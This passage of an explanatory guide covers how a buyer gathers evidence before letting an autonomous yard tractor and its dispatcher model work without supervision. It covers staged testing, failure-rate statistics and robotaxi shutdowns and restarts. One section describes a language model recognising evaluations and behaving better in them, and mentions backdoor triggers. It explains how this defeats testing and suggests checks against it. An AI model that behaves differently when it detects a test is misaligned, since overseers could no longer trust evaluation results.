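The engineer can approve the first four stages. The director should approve stage 5, when the model first controls the tractor, and stage 8, when a mistake could do the most damage. Both should see the test records as well as the signatures. Anyone in the yard may stop a test.

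If a stage fails and the tractor needs a repair, the team goes back to the earliest stage whose test the repair could have affected. For example, if the team replaces a camera bracket, they go back to stage 1, because the camera may now point in a slightly different direction.

Suppose the tractor passes stage 7, but in stage 8 it takes far too long to stop with its first loaded trailer. The mechanic finds that a leaking air hose has left the trailer with almost no braking. From 25 km/h, the tractor's brakes could stop the tractor alone in 8 metres, but with the loaded trailer they would need about 38 metres because the total weight is nearly five times as great. The leak was already there in stage 7, but the empty trailer was too light to reveal it. The team replaces the hose, adds a separate test of the trailer's brakes to stage 7, and repeats that stage before loading anything.

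## How much evidence to require before returning autonomy

Once the tractor has passed all eight stages, it can haul a loaded trailer while a supervisor holds the stop button and a person chooses each job. The buyer wanted a machine that works without either of them. Before removing them, the buyer has to decide how rare dangerous mistakes must be and how long the tractor must run to demonstrate this.

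### From shadow operation to working alone

Shadow operation gives the controller realistic inputs at almost no risk, because a person operates the system. Its main limitation is that the controller's mistakes can't build up. Suppose the driving model would have steered 20 cm too close to a parked trailer. The human driver steers correctly, so the vehicle never gets that close, and the test doesn't show whether the model would have recovered or hit the trailer.

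When the model and the driver choose differently, the model isn't always wrong. An engineer can judge more fairly by comparing the two choices without knowing which was the driver's.

Next, the system proposes each action and a person approves it. This suits the dispatcher, which proposes a job every few minutes, but not the driving model, which adjusts the steering many times a second. People stop checking a system that is nearly always right. If 1% of the dispatcher's proposals are wrong and the yard manager catches nine out of ten, one job in 1,000 goes wrong. If the manager gets bored and catches only half, one in 200 does. The buyer can measure the manager's catch rate by planting a few wrong proposals each week. A real wrong proposal should count against the dispatcher even if the manager stops it.

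After that, the system acts by itself in a small area while a supervisor watches. The buyer then expands the permitted area, working hours, weather conditions and load types, one at a time.

| Step | Who acts | Evidence needed to move on | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | A person | An engineer has explained every serious disagreement | A change to the model; gaps in the recording |
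| Approval of each action | The system, once a person agrees | A set number of proposals with no dangerous one; the approver catches planted errors | A dangerous proposal; an approver who misses planted errors |
| Supervised autonomy in a small area | The system, with a person ready to stop it | A set number of hours without a dangerous failure | The supervisor has to prevent a collision |
| Wider autonomy | The system, with people reviewing its records | New evidence for each new area, load or type of weather | Any serious event; a rise in minor ones; new software; a long idle period |

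### How many hours without a failure

If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). Suppose the buyer wants to show that λ is below some limit *p*. A tractor exactly at the limit would get through the test with probability e^(−pT), and a worse one would get through less often. For 95% confidence, that probability must be no more than 5%:

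e^(−pT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

Testing against a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours. Ten vehicles running day and night would finish in 125 days. One tractor working 2,000 hours a year would need 15 years.

If the test allows one failure, the probability of passing at the limit is e^(−pT)(1 + pT). Setting this to 5% gives pT = 4.74, so the total rises to about 47,400 hours, or 198 days with ten vehicles. The buyer should choose between the two tests beforehand. Stopping at 30,000 hours if there are no failures, but continuing to 47,400 if there is one, gives a bad tractor two chances to pass and lowers the confidence from 95% to about 92%.

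Tractors that fail less often than permitted can still often fail the test. A tractor with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of running for 30,000 hours without a failure, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. To be likely to pass, a tractor needs a failure rate far below the permitted one.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, that nobody changes the system during the test and that the test conditions match the real work. Ten tractors with the same software in the same yard will all meet the same fog, so their 30,000 hours contain fewer independent trials than it seems. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for one kind of dependence by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed. If somebody updates the software on day 100, only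 the last 25 days are direct evidence about the version now running. A test that ends in September, before any ice forms, provides no direct evidence about how the tractors operate on ice.

### Why testing alone can't establish very low rates

Aviation regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. That target isn't absurd, because even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

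In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see a failure.

They then examine two ways around the problem. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have needed 23 fixes to meet the target, and finding the last bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

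Another approach is to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. This would work if the versions failed independently, but in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions each processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everybody. A second driving model may well miss a person in shadow whom the first model also missed.

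Butler and Finelli do allow an exception for systems that make few decisions, because testers can run these faster than real time. The tractor's dispatcher is one such system. The buyer needs 30,000 decisions without a dangerous one to show that fewer than one in 10,000 are dangerous. That would take 500 days in the yard at 60 decisions a day, but only three and a half days on a test computer at ten seconds each. Somebody still has to judge whether each decision was right, which could easily take longer than the test.

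The same calculation applies to road vehicles. American drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles, so a company's cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that they do better. By 2020, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven more than 20 million miles, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

### What earlier knowledge can add

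Bayesian methods combine test results with what the owner had reason to believe beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini show that a test gives little assurance without such reasons. If an observer starts out completely ignorant and sees 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is only 50%.

In the simplest version of their formula, earlier belief counts as failure-free hours already driven. If the buyer has good grounds to be 86% confident that the tractor fails less than once in 10,000 hours, that confidence counts as 20,000 hours, and another 10,000 without failure would raise it to 95%. The buyer needs evidence for the 86%, not just optimism, because it takes the place of ten years of testing.

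Even a well-founded 86% confidence can mislead, because two people who share it may disagree about how bad the tractor is if they're wrong. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, apply a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that this could reduce the testing to a feasible amount if confidence is already fairly high. The owner of an abandoned machine seldom has that much confidence.

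Littlewood and Strigini also suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. They cite guidance for Britain's nuclear industry under which no plant could assume that its safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate protection.

The most practical approach for the tractor is to test its driving model and its separate safety controller individually. If the driving model makes a dangerous mistake less than once in 100 hours, and the safety controller fails to stop the tractor less than once in 100 such mistakes, the two together fail less than once in 10,000 hours. Testing the driving model takes 300 hours, or about eight working weeks, without a dangerous mistake. Testing the safety controller takes 300 trials without a failure. Each result has 95% confidence, so the buyer can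 be at least 90% confident of both.

The trials must resemble the situations in which the driving model fails. A safety controller that stops 300 times for a dummy in bright sunshine may still miss a dummy in shadow that the driving model also missed. The controller should therefore have its own sensors, such as a bumper that cuts the power when pressed, and the buyer should choose the trials from the model's worst cases.

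### Hours from before the shutdown

Most of the hours the old operator ran the tractor no longer count as the earlier evidence, even if there were thousands of them without an accident.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it into a figure for a different environment. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* likewise counts test results only for the version of the software that was tested.

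The record may also overstate the tractor's reliability. A computer counts hours automatically, but people often report failures by hand, and a firm going bankrupt may not bother. The operator might have parked the tractor because of a failure that nobody wrote down.

An owner can count some of the system's past operating record as evidence if the log covers failures as well as hours, hashes show that the software and model are unchanged, the parts that wear have passed new tests, and the work is similar. It helps to decide this separately for each part, since a safety controller with the same program and the same simple job may keep most of its record, while a driving model at a new depot keeps very little.

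In the invented example, the buyer has replaced the driving model, so the old model's hours are not evidence about the new one. Data from the maker's other customers may be more useful. Suppose they have run the current release for 60,000 hours without a dangerous failure. By the 3/p formula, this supports an upper limit of one dangerous failure per 20,000 hours at those depots. But suppose only 5% of those hours involved low flatbed trailers, which make up 30% of the trailers at the buyer's depot. That leaves 3,000 hours of evidence about flatbeds, which supports a limit of only one per 1,000 hours.

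Most companies could not accumulate evidence if they had to start again from zero after every update. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to data on how often human drivers took over during 51 months of Waymo's road tests, while the company kept updating its software. They found the models potentially valuable for planning tests. A trend of improvement can help an owner schedule the next test, but it's a poor reason to skip that test, since the next update may make the system less reliable.

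### How driverless cars came back

Robotaxi companies have stopped and restarted their services several times, usually under pressure from regulators. Most of these pauses lasted months, and the companies kept their staff and records, so restarting was easier for them than for the tractor buyer.

Uber stopped testing self-driving cars after one of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at a phone, and criticised Uber for doing too little to keep operators attentive. In July, Uber's cars returned to Pittsburgh's roads with people driving them. Self-driving tests resumed there on 20 December, with two employees in each car instead of one. The cars drove a short loop at up to 25 mph, and not at night or in wet weather. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving business in December 2020 without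 having launched a driverless service.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, stopped its driverless service in October 2023. A human driver had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the regulator said the company had misrepresented safety information. In April 2024 Cruise resumed driving in Phoenix with people at the wheel, and in May it began supervised self-driving there. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before driverless rides had returned.

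Both companies followed a sensible order, but neither got far enough to show whether its evidence would have justified removing the supervisors. Waymo got that far, but then had to stop again.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, lists what followed:

- In April 2026, there were six events in Phoenix in which Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes.
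- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.
- On 8 June, its safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles.
- On 16 June, it began installing software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car near them.
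- On 25 June, it began to resume freeway driving.

The June date may refer to driving without public passengers. Barmann (2026) reported on 30 July, in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, that public freeway rides were resuming in Phoenix, with the Bay Area and Los Angeles to follow within days. That looks like a staged return, but a few days in one city is far too short a test to reveal a rare failure.

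On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that earlier corrective actions hadn't prevented the new incidents.

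Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure may be true of the company's driving as a whole and still be weak evidence about freeway construction zones, which make up a tiny part of it.

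California's condition for Waymo's return to freeways is better targeted. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their permitted conditions. Such evidence should be counted in encounters rather than miles. To show that its cars enter closed lanes in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with a closure, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters in which no car did so. Three cars meeting the same closure shouldn't count as three independent encounters, because they run similar software and meet the same cones.

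Robotaxi failures in Wuhan, China, were even less independent. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic, according to AI Incident Database's *Entity*. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article by a contributor to a Chinese news site, attributes this to a lost connection with Baidu's servers, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot. Some passengers were stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Stopping is safe in a yard but not in the middle of a ring road, and Cruise's attempt to pull over also did harm. A buyer should test the fallback everywhere the machine might use it, to check, for example, that the tractor won't stop halfway through a gate.

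Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April, and most of the cars spent the next months under covers in car parks. The service returned in early August in outer districts with simpler roads. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu still hadn't published the detailed cause or the changes it had made. Starting on simpler roads limits the harm from a bad manoeuvre but does little to test whether the cars can cope with losing their connection. Baidu could test that by deliberately cutting the connection on a closed track.

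### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a system behaves in a test as it does at work. That may be wrong for a language model. System cards (the reports that AI companies publish about new models), including some from 2026, describe signs that a model detected it was being evaluated. Detecting a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it, but if the model does behave differently, a longer test of the same kind won't help.

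Suppose the dispatcher recognises 90% of simulated jobs as tests and handles all of those correctly. On the rest, and on real jobs, it makes a dangerous decision once in 500. Only 300 of 3,000 simulated jobs would then be informative, and there is a 55% chance that it makes no dangerous decision in them. If it makes none, the buyer would conclude that the rate is below one in 1,000, when the rate on real jobs is one in 500.

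Shadow operation helps because the jobs are real. The dispatcher might still detect that nobody acts on its bookings, so the test software should return realistic replies. The buyer can also compare the dispatcher's decisions on simulated jobs with those on similar real ones, and treat a clear difference as a failure. These checks can't rule out a rare change in behaviour or a backdoor trigger, so the dispatcher's permissions should stay narrow enough that the buyer could recover from its worst decision.

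This problem is less likely in the driving model. The model can still treat a dummy differently from a person, but it would do so because the dummy looks different.

### Monitoring after release

Removing the supervisor also removes the person who noticed near misses. Somebody should review every stop by the safety controller and watch a random sample of recordings of normal operation for mistakes that didn't trigger a stop.

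The buyer needs a rule for when minor events have become common enough to bring back the supervisor. If the safety controller should step in no more than once per 100 hours, about two interventions are expected in 200 hours at most. At that rate, six or more would occur by chance in only 1.7% of 200-hour periods, so six is a reasonable threshold. If the true rate had tripled, the rule would have a 55% chance of detecting it within one 200-hour period. The supervisor should return after a single collision with a person, or a single near miss in which only luck prevented a collision.

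A second failure of the same kind after a repair should return the system to an earlier stage than the first did, because it suggests that somebody misunderstood the cause. Waymo's cars entered construction zones in April, May and November, with changes made between the incidents.

For the invented tractor, the director sets these conditions for driving without a supervisor:

- The tractor works only in two fenced lanes where nobody walks, from 06:00 to 20:00, at up to 10 km/h.
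- The driving model completes 300 supervised hours there without a dangerous failure.
- The safety controller passes 300 trials, chosen from the situations the model handles worst.
- The dispatcher proposes 300 jobs in a row with no dangerous or unauthorised one. It may then assign moves within the lanes, but a person still approves anything that costs money or changes a booking.
- The permission ends after 90 days unless the director renews it. It ends at once if anyone changes the software or the tractor stands idle for two weeks.

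In hour 212, at dusk, the supervisor has to stop the tractor as it approaches a parked flatbed. The recording shows that the model never detected the trailer's low deck. The director moves the flatbeds to another part of the depot and allows the tractor to run only in daylight.

Of the 212 hours in the log, 140 were in daylight with no flatbed nearby, and the yard manager suggests counting those. The director refuses, because after any failure someone can redraw the limits to exclude it. The count restarts from zero, and about eight weeks later the tractor completes 300 clean hours. It now works alone in daylight, and a driver moves the flatbeds.
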